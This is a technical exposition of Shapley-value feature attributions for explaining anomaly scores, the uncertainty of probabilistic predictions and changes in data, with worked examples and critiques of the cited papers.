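In the first row, an attribution of zero means that a feature is as unusual as average. A feature's square averages 1, so a removed feature still adds 0.5 to the score. When present, x2 adds the same amount, so its attribution is zero. A feature at its mean would get −0.5, because it makes the input look more normal than average.

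In the second row, zero means "as normal as possible". The density at (3, 1) is about 148 times lower than at the peak, with x1 contributing a factor of 90 and x2 a factor of 1.6. Even ordinary features receive some attribution here. For an input with 200 independent, ordinary features, the attributions would sum to about 100 nats, compared with about zero in the first row.

The total varies from input to input under both rules. But people mostly ask for explanations of alarms, and a detector raises an alarm only when the score passes a threshold, so a large total is expected for those inputs.

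### Removing a feature by making it look normal

Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores*, extend the second rule to other detectors. Their payoff function is

$$v(S)=\min_{y}\;e(y)\quad\text{with } y_S=x_S \text{ and } y \text{ near } x.$$

The features in S keep their values, and the others take the values that give the lowest score in a neighbourhood of x. The payoff is therefore the part of the anomaly that the features in S cause regardless of the others' values.

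Takeishi and Kawahara argue that a good replacement value should depend both on the input and on which features are still present. Conditional removal meets this requirement, unlike a fixed baseline such as the average of the training data, which depends on neither. Takeishi (2019) had used conditional removal in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, for a detector that compresses data linearly and scores how badly it rebuilds each input. But conditional averages are hard to compute for most other models, and they come from a distribution learned on normal data, which is unreliable where anomalies lie.

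Holding one more feature fixed narrows the search for the minimum, so the minimum can only stay the same or rise. Every marginal contribution is therefore zero or positive, and no feature can get a negative attribution for making the input look more normal.

The total is the score of x minus the lowest score nearby, so it depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Choosing a neighbourhood by hand for every input is impractical, and Takeishi and Kawahara instead add a penalty for moving away from x. The search then minimises

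$$e(y)+\frac{\gamma}{|\bar S|}\sum_{i\in\bar S}\operatorname{dist}(y_i,x_i),$$

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The payoff is the score at the resulting point, without the penalty.

This still takes one search per subset. A shortcut is to run one search with every feature free and one with each single feature held fixed. For a larger subset, the values of the removed features come from the average of the solutions for its members and the solution with every feature free. On breast cancer data with nine features, this reduced the time per input from 278 seconds to 7 for one detector and ranked the features just as accurately. The shortcut affects how the total is divided among the features but not the total itself, because the payoffs with all features and with none stay the same.

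### Finding the altered feature

Takeishi and Kawahara tested the method on six public data sets with between 6 and 274 features. They trained the detectors on normal data only and used four kinds of score, which makes 24 combinations of data set and score. Some of the scores were reconstruction errors, which are not measured in nats.

In the main test, they changed one feature in each of a set of normal inputs, usually by one to two standard deviations, and checked how highly the attributions ranked that feature. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the changed feature always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

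| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising removal | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| SHAP, with the 8 nearest training inputs as baselines | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, with the mean as baseline | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| SHAP, with 8 cluster centres as baselines | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Minimising removal leads only slightly in the median but by much more in the lower quartile, so its main advantage is that it fails less often. The two SHAP rows differ only in their baselines, and the median is twice as high when the baselines are close to the input.

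Scoring each feature by itself also worked fairly well. In the 12 combinations that allow it, its median was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for minimising removal. But it can fail badly. With a Gaussian mixture as the detector on the Musk data set, which has 166 features, it scored 0.08 and minimising removal scored 0.97.

Attributions are harder to test on real anomalies, because nobody knows which features made them anomalous. Takeishi and Kawahara trained a classifier on inputs labelled normal or anomalous, and took the feature with the largest SHAP attribution as the right answer. This reintroduces labels, and it checks one attribution against another. Only three data sets had enough clear cases. On Musk, minimising removal never scored above 0.14. A simpler measure, the distance each feature moves when all features can change to lower the anomaly score, scored at least 0.63. Takeishi and Kawahara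 could not explain this result and recommend using several methods together. Like the masking tests of encoders, both tests check only the ranking of features.

### When the cause lies in a pair

Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room, and their standardised readings have a correlation of 0.9. One now reads 1 and the other −1. Each reading is only one standard deviation from its mean, which is ordinary, but the two are nearly always close and now differ by two standard deviations. The score is 10, whereas it would be about 0.5 if both read 1. The average score is 1, so the attributions sum to 9, and each reading gets 4.5 because their roles are symmetric.

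These attributions add up exactly to 10 − 1, the score minus its average. Two independent features that are each 3.16 standard deviations from their means also have a score of 10, an average of 1 and attributions of 4.5 and 4.5. The attributions therefore don't show whether each reading is abnormal by itself, as in this second case, or normal by itself, as with the thermometers.

An interaction term can distinguish the two cases. For two features it is

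$$I_{12}=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\emptyset),$$

which measures what the features add together beyond what each adds alone. When there are more features, the Shapley interaction index averages this difference over subsets of the others. With conditional removal, the thermometers have an interaction term of 10 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 9, the entire total. For the two independent features it is 10 − 5.5 − 5.5 + 1 = 0.

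Other removal rules give the thermometers a different interaction term:

| Removal rule | Neither | One reading only | Both | Each gets | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 5.26 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Mean as baseline | 0 | 2.63 | 10 | 5 | 4.74 |
| Minimising | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Marginal removal produces mostly pairs of readings that disagree, so the average score is already 5.26 when only one of the actual readings is present. The interaction term is then close to zero, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that each reading is suspicious on its own.

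For any Gaussian score, each feature's conditional attribution is exactly 0.5 lower than its attribution from minimising removal, if the search can reach the lowest score. The two rules therefore rank the features in the same order and give the same interaction terms.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, use the mean as the baseline. They divide the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is twice the Gaussian score. Their rule is fast because the Shapley value reduces to

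$$\phi_k=(x_k-\mu_k)\sum_j\omega_{jk}(x_j-\mu_j),$$

where the ω's are the entries of Σ⁻¹, so there is no need to go through the subsets. The interaction term for features j and k is 2(x_j − μ_j)(x_k − μ_k)ω_jk, and larger groups have none. The paper also states that replacing removed features with their means gives the same distance as leaving them out and using only the remaining ones. This is true only without correlation. For one thermometer alone the score is 0.5, not 2.63.

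Listing the interaction term of 9 next to the two attributions of 4.5 would count the joint effect twice. Tsai and colleagues note that the Shapley interaction index no longer satisfies efficiency once pairs are included. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proposes a version that satisfies it. With conditional removal, this version gives each thermometer 0 and the pair 9. However, listing every pair can make the explanation too long, since 166 features have 13,695 pairs.

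### Which reading is wrong?

From an interaction term of 9, the technician can tell that the thermometers disagree, but not which one is faulty. More sensors help, because a faulty one then disagrees with several others. This may be why changing a single feature was a fairly easy test for Takeishi and Kawahara's method.

The attributions can depend on the baseline even with five variables. In an example by Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, all five have a mean of 0 and correlations of 0.9, and their values are 0, 1, 2, 2.2 and 2.5. When distance is measured from the mean, their contributions to the squared distance are 0, −5.07, 9.87, 15.26 and 24.84, which suggests that the last three values are too high. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser then choose a reference point close to what the last three values would predict, between 2.0 and 2.3 for every variable. The contributions become 34.89, 7.07, −0.86, 1.28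 and 4.88, which suggests instead that the first two values are too low. Each set of contributions adds up exactly to the squared distance from its own reference point.

Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, asked whether Shapley values find faulty sensors better than a simpler test that scores each sensor alone. Their value function assigns each set of sensors the negative log of the joint density of that set's readings under normal conditions, so the method needs no examples of faults.

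If the sensors are independent, the log density is a sum with one term per sensor. A given sensor then adds the same amount to every subset it joins, so its Shapley value equals its own score and the extra computation provides no new information. Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, proved a similar result for detectors that also have a model of the attack.

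Blum and colleagues also simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and put a fault in only the second. As the fault grew, the probability that the Shapley test flagged the healthy sensor approached 1. The simpler test's false alarm rate stayed the same because that test doesn't use the other sensor's reading.

For example, suppose the healthy sensor reads 0 and the faulty one 5, in standard deviations. Leaving out the constants, the scores are 0 for the healthy sensor alone, 12.5 for the faulty one alone and 34.7 for both. The attributions are then 11.1 for the healthy sensor and 23.6 for the faulty one. The healthy sensor's attribution grows with the square of the fault, so a large enough fault pushes it past any fixed threshold. The faulty sensor still ranks first, so these attributions are safer for deciding which sensor to inspect first than for deciding whether a particular sensor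 is faulty. The simpler test, however, would miss the two thermometers that disagree.

### When there is an outcome to compare with

Sometimes the anomaly is a gap between a prediction and what happened. Suppose a model predicts a building's energy use, f(x), from the weather and the time of day, and the meter shows a much higher value, y. Here y is a label, and the building's manager wants to know which inputs account for the gap between f(x) and y.

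Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, point out that ordinary Shapley values don't answer this question, because they add up to f(x) minus the average prediction and don't depend on y. Suppose the model predicts 100 − 2t units of energy at an outdoor temperature of t degrees. If the average temperature is 15 degrees, the average prediction is 70. On a 10-degree day the model predicts 80, so temperature's attribution is 10, whether the meter shows 60, 80 or 100.

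Idé and Abe prove that dividing the deviation f(x) − y among the features gives the same Shapley values as dividing f(x), because the observed y is the same in every payoff and cancels from every marginal contribution. They conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining anomalies measured by this deviation.

That conclusion is too broad, because y cancels only when the payoff is linear in y. With squared error as the payoff and a 15-degree day as the baseline, temperature's attribution depends on y. If the meter reads 100, using the actual temperature reduces the squared error from 900 to 400, so temperature gets −500. If it reads 60, the squared error rises from 100 to 400, so temperature gets +300. The analyst still has to choose the baseline from which these attributions are measured.

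Idé and Abe propose a method called likelihood compensation. It searches for a small change δ to the inputs that would make the observed outcome look normal:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\left\{\frac{[y-f(x+\delta)]^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\nu\lVert\delta\rVert_1\right\}.$$

Here σ² is the usual size of the squared error for similar inputs, and the last two terms keep the change small and limited to a few features. Without these penalties, a reading of 100 in the example gives a change of −10 degrees, since the consumption would have been normal on a freezing day. A reading of 60 gives +10 degrees. Each attribution is in its feature's own unit, and the attributions don't have to sum to any particular value. The method doesn't need the training data.

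In an artificial test, Idé and Abe used two points with the same input but outcomes of +1 and −1. Likelihood compensation gave the two points opposite attributions, while Shapley values and integrated gradients gave them identical ones because, as the proof showed, those methods don't depend on y. The methods differed less on three real data sets, two about house prices and one about diabetes. For the five largest outliers in each, the top quarter of features ranked by Shapley value had an average overlap of 67% to 80% with the top quarter ranked by likelihood compensation. The signs agreed for 65% to 86% of features. Nobody knew the true causes of these outliers, so the comparison can't show which method is more accurate.

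The best evidence comes from an office building in India, where a commercial model predicted hourly energy use. Consumption was anomalous on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. Around Thursday 19 October, likelihood compensation singled out the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday, as if the building had followed its weekend pattern. 2 and 19 October were national holidays missing from the model's calendar, so the equipment was probably not at fault. Idé and Abe did not compute Shapley values for the building because they had no training data to average over.

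## The uncertainty of a prediction

Some models output a probability for each possible outcome instead of a single value. A user can then ask why a prediction is certain or uncertain, as well as why it is high or low, and get an answer before anyone knows the outcome.

Ordinary SHAP values don't show which features make a prediction uncertain. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two independent features, x and z, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome follows a Gaussian distribution with mean x and standard deviation z. The best single prediction is x, so x gets the whole difference from the average prediction and z gets zero. But z determines how far off the prediction is likely to be. About 95% of outcomes lie within 0.2 of the prediction when z is 0.1, and within 1.8 when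 z is 0.9.

Watson and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but divide a measure of uncertainty instead of the prediction.

### Entropy and divergence

The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p. It is 1 bit for an outcome with a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for one with a probability of 1/8. Entropy is the average surprise when outcomes follow the distribution p:

$$H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

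A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits, because its tosses are rarely surprising. Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

Divergence (in full, Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two distributions:

$$D(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average extra surprise of someone who relies on the probabilities q when the outcomes follow p. Someone who expects a fair coin to land heads 99% of the time has an average surprise of 3.33 bits instead of 1 bit, so the divergence is 2.33 bits. The divergence is zero only when p and q are the same.

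### Dividing a loss requires the outcome

A common way to score a probabilistic prediction is the log loss, which is the surprise of the outcome that occurred. LossSHAP, an extension of SHAP, divides a model's loss on one input among the features. With the log loss, the payoff is

$$v_L(S)=-\log_2 p(y\mid x_S),$$

where p(y | x_S) is the probability of the actual outcome y given only the features in S. A negative attribution means that the feature made this prediction more accurate.

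Suppose 10% of a lender's applicants default, and a model given all of one applicant's features predicts a 30% risk of default. If the applicant defaults, the features reduce the loss from 3.32 to 1.74 bits, so their attributions sum to −1.58. If the applicant repays, the features raise the loss from 0.15 to 0.51 bits, so their attributions sum to +0.36. At the time of the application, the lender doesn't yet know which total to divide among the features.

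The lender can still divide the expected loss among the features by using the model's own probabilities in place of the label. The predicted probability of default is 30%, so the expected change in the loss is 0.3 × (−1.58) + 0.7 × 0.36 = −0.22 bits. By additivity and scaling, each feature's attribution is the same weighted average of its attributions for the two outcomes.

Reversing the sign gives 0.22 bits, which is the divergence of the applicant's predicted distribution from the prior, the distribution for all applicants.

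### Three games and their totals

Watson and colleagues study several games of this kind. In the table, Y is the unknown outcome, H(Y | x) is its entropy given all the features of the input x, and H(Y) is its entropy given none. The last column continues the lender's example, assuming a fifth of applicants have a risk of 30% and the rest 5%.

| Game | Payoff of S | Total | Lender's total, in bits |
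|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Minus the divergence of the full prediction from the prediction based on S | $D(p(Y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(Y))$ | 0.22 |
| Information gain | Minus the entropy of the outcome given S | $H(Y)-H(Y\mid x)$ | −0.41 |
| Average entropy | The entropy of the full prediction, averaged over the removed features | $H(Y\mid x)-\mathbb{E}[H(Y\mid X)]$ | 0.48 |

The divergence is positive because the features changed the prediction. The information gain is negative because they made the outcome harder to predict, since a risk of 30% is closer to an even chance than a risk of 10%. Information gain can be negative for a single input, but not when averaged over all inputs. The last total is positive because this applicant's prediction is more uncertain than the model's average prediction.

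In the Gaussian example, z gets an attribution in the average-entropy game but not in ordinary SHAP. The outcome is continuous, so its entropy is computed from a density instead of probabilities. A Gaussian with standard deviation z has an entropy of ln z + 1.42 nats, which averages 0.42 over all values of z, so z gets the difference, ln z + 1. This is −1.30 nats when z is 0.1 and +0.89 when z is 0.9, while x gets zero.

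Watson and colleagues also connect the divergence and information-gain games to conditional independence. In both games, adding a feature to a given subset leaves the payoff unchanged for every possible input if and only if the outcome is independent of that feature once the features in the subset are known. In ordinary SHAP, this independence guarantees a zero contribution, but a feature can also contribute zero when the outcome depends on it.

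A zero for one input is weaker evidence. In an example from Watson and colleagues, learning a feature's value moves the probability of the outcome from 0.4 to 0.6, while the full prediction is 0.5. Both values are equally far from the full prediction, so the feature's contribution at that step is zero in the divergence game. They prove that such exact coincidences are vanishingly rare but warn that near coincidences may be common in finite data.

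### Two fair bits

The independence result doesn't cover the average-entropy game, as this example shows. Two features are independent fair bits, and the outcome is their exclusive or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A model has learned this rule perfectly. The table gives the payoffs for the input (1, 0).

| What is divided | Neither bit | First only | Second only | Both | Each bit gets |
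|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Information gain, in bits | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average entropy, in bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the information-gain game, knowing one bit leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, and knowing the second removes all the uncertainty. Each bit comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half a bit of information. In the average-entropy game, every payoff is zero because the model's prediction for every complete input has zero entropy.

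The two games treat a removed feature differently. The information-gain game averages the predictions over the feature's possible values and then takes the entropy, so not knowing the feature counts as uncertainty. The average-entropy game takes the entropy of each complete prediction and then averages those entropies. When one bit is missing, the two results differ by 1 bit, which is the information in the missing bit.

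Both answers are correct. The two features each provided half a bit of information about the outcome, one bit in total. The model is no more certain about this input than about any other, so there is no difference in certainty to explain. A reader goes wrong only by taking the zeros to mean that the outcome doesn't depend on the bits.

The average-entropy game is easier to compute because the analyst can replace the model's output with its entropy and run ordinary SHAP software. The information-gain game requires a predictive distribution for every subset of features. For a classifier this is not much harder, because the analyst can get each distribution by averaging the predicted probabilities over suitable values of the removed features.

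### Separating the mean from the spread

Watson and colleagues used the average-entropy game in all their experiments. The clearest test used artificial data with ten features. The first five determined the variance of the outcome, and the other five determined its mean. They fitted one model to 2,000 examples to predict the outcome, and a second to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared error. For Gaussian errors, splitting this logarithm among the features is equivalent to splitting the entropy, apart from a factor of two.

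The table shows the range that held about 90% of each feature's attributions, averaged over 50 repetitions, for four of the ten features.

| Feature | What it determines | Attributions for the prediction | Attributions for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | Variance | −0.07 to 0.09 | −0.23 to 0.30 |
| x4 | Variance | −0.09 to 0.10 | −0.48 to 1.03 |
| x9 | Mean | −4.59 to 4.13 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
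| x10 | Mean | −1.89 to 1.93 | −0.05 to 0.07 |

The two models relied on different features, as they should. For the uncertainty, the narrowest range among the five relevant features (x3) was nearly three times as wide as the widest range among the irrelevant ones (x9). On new inputs, the ranges contained 89.5% to 90.4% of the attributions. Computing the explanations required no labels, but training the second model did, because it was trained on the first model's errors.

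Watson and colleagues then ranked the features when some of their values were missing, to help choose which values to collect. They used 5,000 examples and deleted up to half of the entries. With half missing, the area under the ROC curve was 0.682, meaning a relevant feature ranked above an irrelevant one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not measure how much collecting the top-ranked values would improve the predictions.

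In experiments on four public data sets, a feature had large attributions for uncertainty after a little noise was added to it. The experiments also included explanations of image and text classifiers, but readers have to judge those by eye. For example, the small lower loop of a handwritten 8 made a network less certain that the digit was not a 3.

For the images, they divided two kinds of uncertainty among the input features separately. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. They estimated both by running 50 randomly thinned versions of the network. If half of the versions give one of two classes a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each version's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which counts as aleatoric. The remaining 0.53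 bits measure the disagreement among versions and count as epistemic.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) object in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the aleatoric part is only a guess based on what the model has learned so far. It may be above or below the true noise in the data. The noise attributed to a patch of pixels could therefore change with more training, even though the noise in the data stays the same.

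Sampling error can also spoil attributions of uncertainty. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested a different method, which explains the prediction of each version of a network and uses the variance of a feature's attributions across versions as that feature's share of the uncertainty. They repeated the calculation with new random seeds on wine data with 11 features. The rank correlation between runs was 0.97 with integrated gradients but 0.005 with sampled Shapley values, which means the Shapley ranking was essentially random.

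The sampled attributions were also almost equal across the 11 features, which suggests that sampling noise had hidden the differences. This problem is specific to methods that measure variance, because sampling noise adds to the variance of every feature. In an entropy game, noise makes the attributions less precise but does not systematically increase them if the payoffs are accurate.

### Outputs with several dependent parts

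A forecast often has several parts, such as electricity demand at noon and at 1 p.m. Each part has its own uncertainty, and the errors may be correlated, because if demand is higher than expected at noon, it is probably higher than expected at 1 p.m. too. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) extends the average-entropy game to such forecasts at three levels. Level 1 divides the entropy of each part separately. Level 2 divides the entropy that remains in each part once the earlier parts are known. Level 3 divides the entropy of the whole forecast.

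Suppose both errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. One feature determines only whether their correlation is 0 or 0.9, and the two cases are equally common. The table gives the entropies in nats and the feature's attribution when the correlation is 0.9.

| What is divided | Uncorrelated | Correlation 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: noon | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Level 1: 1 p.m. | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 |
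| Level 2: noon | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Level 2: 1 p.m., given noon | 1.42 | 0.59 | −0.42 |
| Level 3: both | 2.84 | 2.01 | −0.42 |

The feature gets zero at Level 1 because it doesn't affect either hour by itself. At Level 2 it gets −0.42 for 1 p.m., because knowing the demand at noon now makes the demand at 1 p.m. easier to predict.

The chain rule of entropy links Levels 2 and 3. For an output with T parts,

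$$H(Y_1,\dots,Y_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(Y_t\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1}).$$

The uncertainty of the whole output equals the uncertainty of its first part, plus the uncertainty that remains in the second part once the first is known, and so on. The same equation holds for the payoffs of every subset of features. Because Shapley values are additive, a feature's Level 2 attributions therefore sum to its Level 3 attribution, and Level 2 shows where in the forecast a joint effect occurs. The individual Level 2 attributions depend on the order of the parts, but their sum does not. Forecasts have a natural order in time, but many other outputs have no natural order.

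Levels 1 and 3 differ by the total correlation, which is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. It is zero when the parts are independent and 0.83 nats when the correlation in the example is 0.9. Koenen and colleagues also divide the total correlation among the features and call the result the cross-component attribution. For each feature, this equals the sum of the Level 1 attributions minus the Level 3 attribution, which in the example is 0 − (−0.42) = 0.42. A positive value means the feature strengthens the dependence between parts.

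The method was tested on an artificial forecast with four parts and four features with known roles. The first feature set only the mean, the second set the variances, the third affected both variances and correlations, and the fourth set only the correlations. For an input with a correlation of about 0.92 between neighbouring parts, the first feature got zero at every level. The fourth got zero at Level 1 but had the largest negative attributions at Level 2. Analysing each part separately would have missed the fourth feature's effect. By the rigidity theorem of Biccari and colleagues, any rule that applies the four axioms to the vector of separate entropies will also miss it.

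A negative joint attribution doesn't always mean less risk. In the electricity example, the correlation lowers the joint entropy but raises the standard deviation of total two-hour demand from 1.41 to 1.95 megawatts, because the errors no longer tend to cancel. A supplier buying for both hours therefore faces more uncertainty, and would do better to divide the entropy of the total demand among the features.

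### Comparing DeepAR with Chronos

Koenen and colleagues used the cross-component attributions to compare two forecasters of electricity use. DeepAR is a neural network that they trained on the data, and it forecasts one step at a time, with a Gaussian distribution for each step. Chronos-T5 is a larger model pretrained on many kinds of time series, and they used it without further training. Each forecast covered a day in 12 two-hour blocks.

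The inputs were a week of past use and three calendar features, 87 numbers in all. Koenen and colleagues grouped them into six players so they could evaluate all 64 subsets. For each subset they used 25 sets of replacement values and simulated 1,000 possible days for each set, or about 1.6 million simulated days per forecast.

For 100 forecasts each from DeepAR and Chronos, Koenen and colleagues added up the absolute cross-component attributions and divided by the sum of the absolute cross-component and joint attributions. This share was much larger for Chronos, although the two models' point forecasts were about equally accurate, with average errors of 0.127 times average use for DeepAR and 0.13 times for Chronos. They regard the share as a practical measure of how much joint structure a forecaster has learned.

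The share of cross-component attributions is a poor measure of how strongly the errors depend on each other. The attributions divide the difference between the dependence in one forecast and the average dependence, so the cross-component attributions would be zero for a model whose errors always have a correlation of 0.9. A high share means that the dependence changes with the input, but neither the share nor the accuracy of the point forecasts shows whether these changes are correct.

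The share for Chronos is also uncertain. Koenen and colleagues had to estimate entropies from the simulated days, and used two methods. One assumes that the dependence between blocks is Gaussian, and the other uses distances between neighbouring samples. The methods gave very similar results for DeepAR but substantially different ones for Chronos. Using more samples can increase the error, as it did for a fully Gaussian estimate in a separate test on heavy-tailed data, because the estimate was converging to the wrong value.

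### Whose uncertainty is it?

Measuring uncertainty in bits seems to solve the problem of units. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss for every classifier, unlike the squared length of a representation, whose meaning varies between classifiers.

This advantage is smaller when the outcome is continuous. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and the logarithm of the price is Gaussian with the same standard deviation for every house. If the analyst divides the entropy of the log price among the features, every feature gets zero. But if the entropy of the price itself is divided, a feature that doubles the typical price adds 0.69 nats, because the same percentage error is twice as large in euros. The divergence game avoids this problem, since divergence is the same for prices and log prices.

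A more serious limitation is that the entropy is calculated from the model's own probabilities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) describes entropy as the average log loss a model would have if its probabilities were correct. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to outcomes that occur only 80% of the time. Its entropy is 0.08 bits, but its actual log loss averages 1.34 bits. The attributions would still sum exactly to 0.08 bits minus the average entropy, and they would not show that the model is overconfident.

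*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) splits the average surprise of a model's simulated outcomes under the true distribution into epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty and the divergence of the model's average prediction from the truth. The first two can be computed from the model alone, but the divergence depends on the true distribution, and estimating that requires observed outcomes.

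A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, its 90% intervals should contain 90% of outcomes. Poor calibration doesn't always distort the attributions. If a Gaussian forecaster's standard deviations are all half of what they should be, every entropy is too low by 0.69 nats, and the error cancels when the average entropy is subtracted. But if the true standard deviation is the same every day and the model halves it only at weekends, the day of the week gets −0.50 nats on a Saturday and +0.20 on a Monday, although it has no effect on the true uncertainty.

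Errors of both kinds occur in practice. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 forecasters on 55 combinations of data and settings. The share of outcomes below a predicted quantile was off by an average of 10 percentage points for the version of Chronos-T5 that Koenen and colleagues explained, and by 5 for the newer Chronos-Bolt. Adjusting the Chronos-T5 quantiles with outcomes from earlier forecasts reduced the error by 62%. Most of the Chronos-T5 error seemed to be the same across forecasts, so much of it may cancel out of the Level 1 attributions.

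Other errors depended on the forecast. When a small version of Chronos-T5 predicted congestion on Seattle's roads, 29% of the measured speeds exceeded a level that only 10% should have. These errors largely cancelled out when averaged over all forecasts, and the adjustment hardly reduced them because it changes every forecast in the same way.

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, are more positive about such models. They tested five, including Chronos-Bolt, on six data sets. Errors were mostly near or below 5 percentage points, and the models were not systematically overconfident. *Chronos-2* (2026) presents a newer model in the series and reports that this model had the best calibration in 23 of 24 comparisons. Yet on one of the Seattle data sets, the model's 90% intervals contained only 77% of later outcomes.

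The tests by Adler and colleagues and in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* check each step of a forecast separately. A forecaster could pass them even if it had the wrong correlation between every pair of steps. Its cross-component attributions would then divide up a dependence that doesn't exist.

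## Detecting changed data before labels arrive

A lender that grants a loan today may not know for years whether the borrower will repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Meanwhile, the mix of applicants may change. A new branch may attract younger people, for whom the credit model may be less accurate. The lender would like to notice such a change before the defaults come in.

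*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes using attributions to detect changed data. The method tests whether thousands of new attributions, taken together, differ from the old ones, so nobody needs to read the explanation for any one applicant. The two sets may differ even if no single applicant is unusual.

### Telling old attributions from new

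The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the model on old data with known outcomes, and set aside some old inputs that it doesn't see during training.
2. Compute attributions for these held-out inputs and for the new inputs. Each input gives a list of numbers, one per feature.
3. Mark each list as old or new, and train a second model, the detector, to tell them apart. Mougan Navarro mostly uses logistic regression, which bases its answer on a weighted sum of the attributions.
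4. Test the detector on lists it has not seen, and compute the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how reliably it ranks new lists above old ones.
5. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, look at the detector's weights to see which features' attributions have changed.

The detector does need labels, but only "old" and "new", which the lender always knows.

If the old and new attributions have the same distribution, no detector can do better than guessing, so the AUC should be about 0.5. A statistical test can then show whether an AUC slightly above 0.5 is more than chance. When Mougan Navarro assigned people to two groups at random, the AUC was 0.501, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.494 to 0.507. An AUC of 0.5 doesn't prove that the distributions are the same, because the detector may be too simple to find a difference.

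### What efficiency guarantees

Each prediction is the sum of its SHAP attributions plus a constant, here the average prediction on the old data. If the joint distribution of the attributions stays the same, so does the distribution of the predictions. Any change in the distribution of the predictions therefore means that the joint distribution of the attributions has changed too. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proves this for two groups of people, and the same proof works for two periods.

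This works only if the constant stays fixed. Suppose a model outputs its only feature, and that feature's distribution shifts up by 1, from a mean of 0 to a mean of 1. The attributions rise by 1 if we subtract the old mean, but their distribution doesn't change if we subtract the new one. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) make an error on this point in an appendix to *Explanation Shift*, a journal article based on the same research as the thesis. They subtract the new mean from the new data and conclude that the attributions have changed, although their own formulas give identical distributions before and after the shift.

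The guarantee also requires checking the joint distribution of the attributions, as an example adapted from the thesis shows. A model outputs x1 − x2, and each feature is 0 or 1 equally often in both the old and new data. The two features are always equal in the old data, so every prediction is 0. After the change they always differ, and every prediction is 1 or −1. Yet each feature's attribution is still 0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, so checking one feature at a time doesn't detect the change.

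Logistic regression also fails here because the attributions are symmetric around zero in both periods, so every weighted sum of them gives an AUC of 0.5. A detector that checks whether the two attributions have the same sign would separate the periods perfectly, as would a plot of the predictions. Efficiency guarantees that the change is present in the attributions, but a particular detector may still miss it.

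### Which changes leave a trace

Suppose a model outputs x1 + x2 and ignores a third feature, x3. The features are independent, with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 in the old data. The table shows which distributions change in four cases when attributions are computed by marginal removal, with the old data as the baseline.

| What happens | Inputs | Attributions | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
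| The means of x1 and x2 both rise to 1 | Change | Change | Change |
| The mean of x1 rises to 1 and that of x2 falls to −1 | Change | Change | Same |
| The mean of x3 rises to 1 | Change | Same | Same |
| Outcomes depend on the features in a new way | Same | Same | Same |

The second case shows that attributions can change even when predictions don't. The attributions of x1 and x2 move by +1 and −1, which cancel in the sum. A detector that uses only the predictions has an AUC of 0.5, while logistic regression on the attributions can reach 0.84. For example, a lender's applicants could now have higher incomes but also more debt, so their risk scores look the same as before. The model may be less accurate for these applicants, but the lender couldn't tell from the scores alone.

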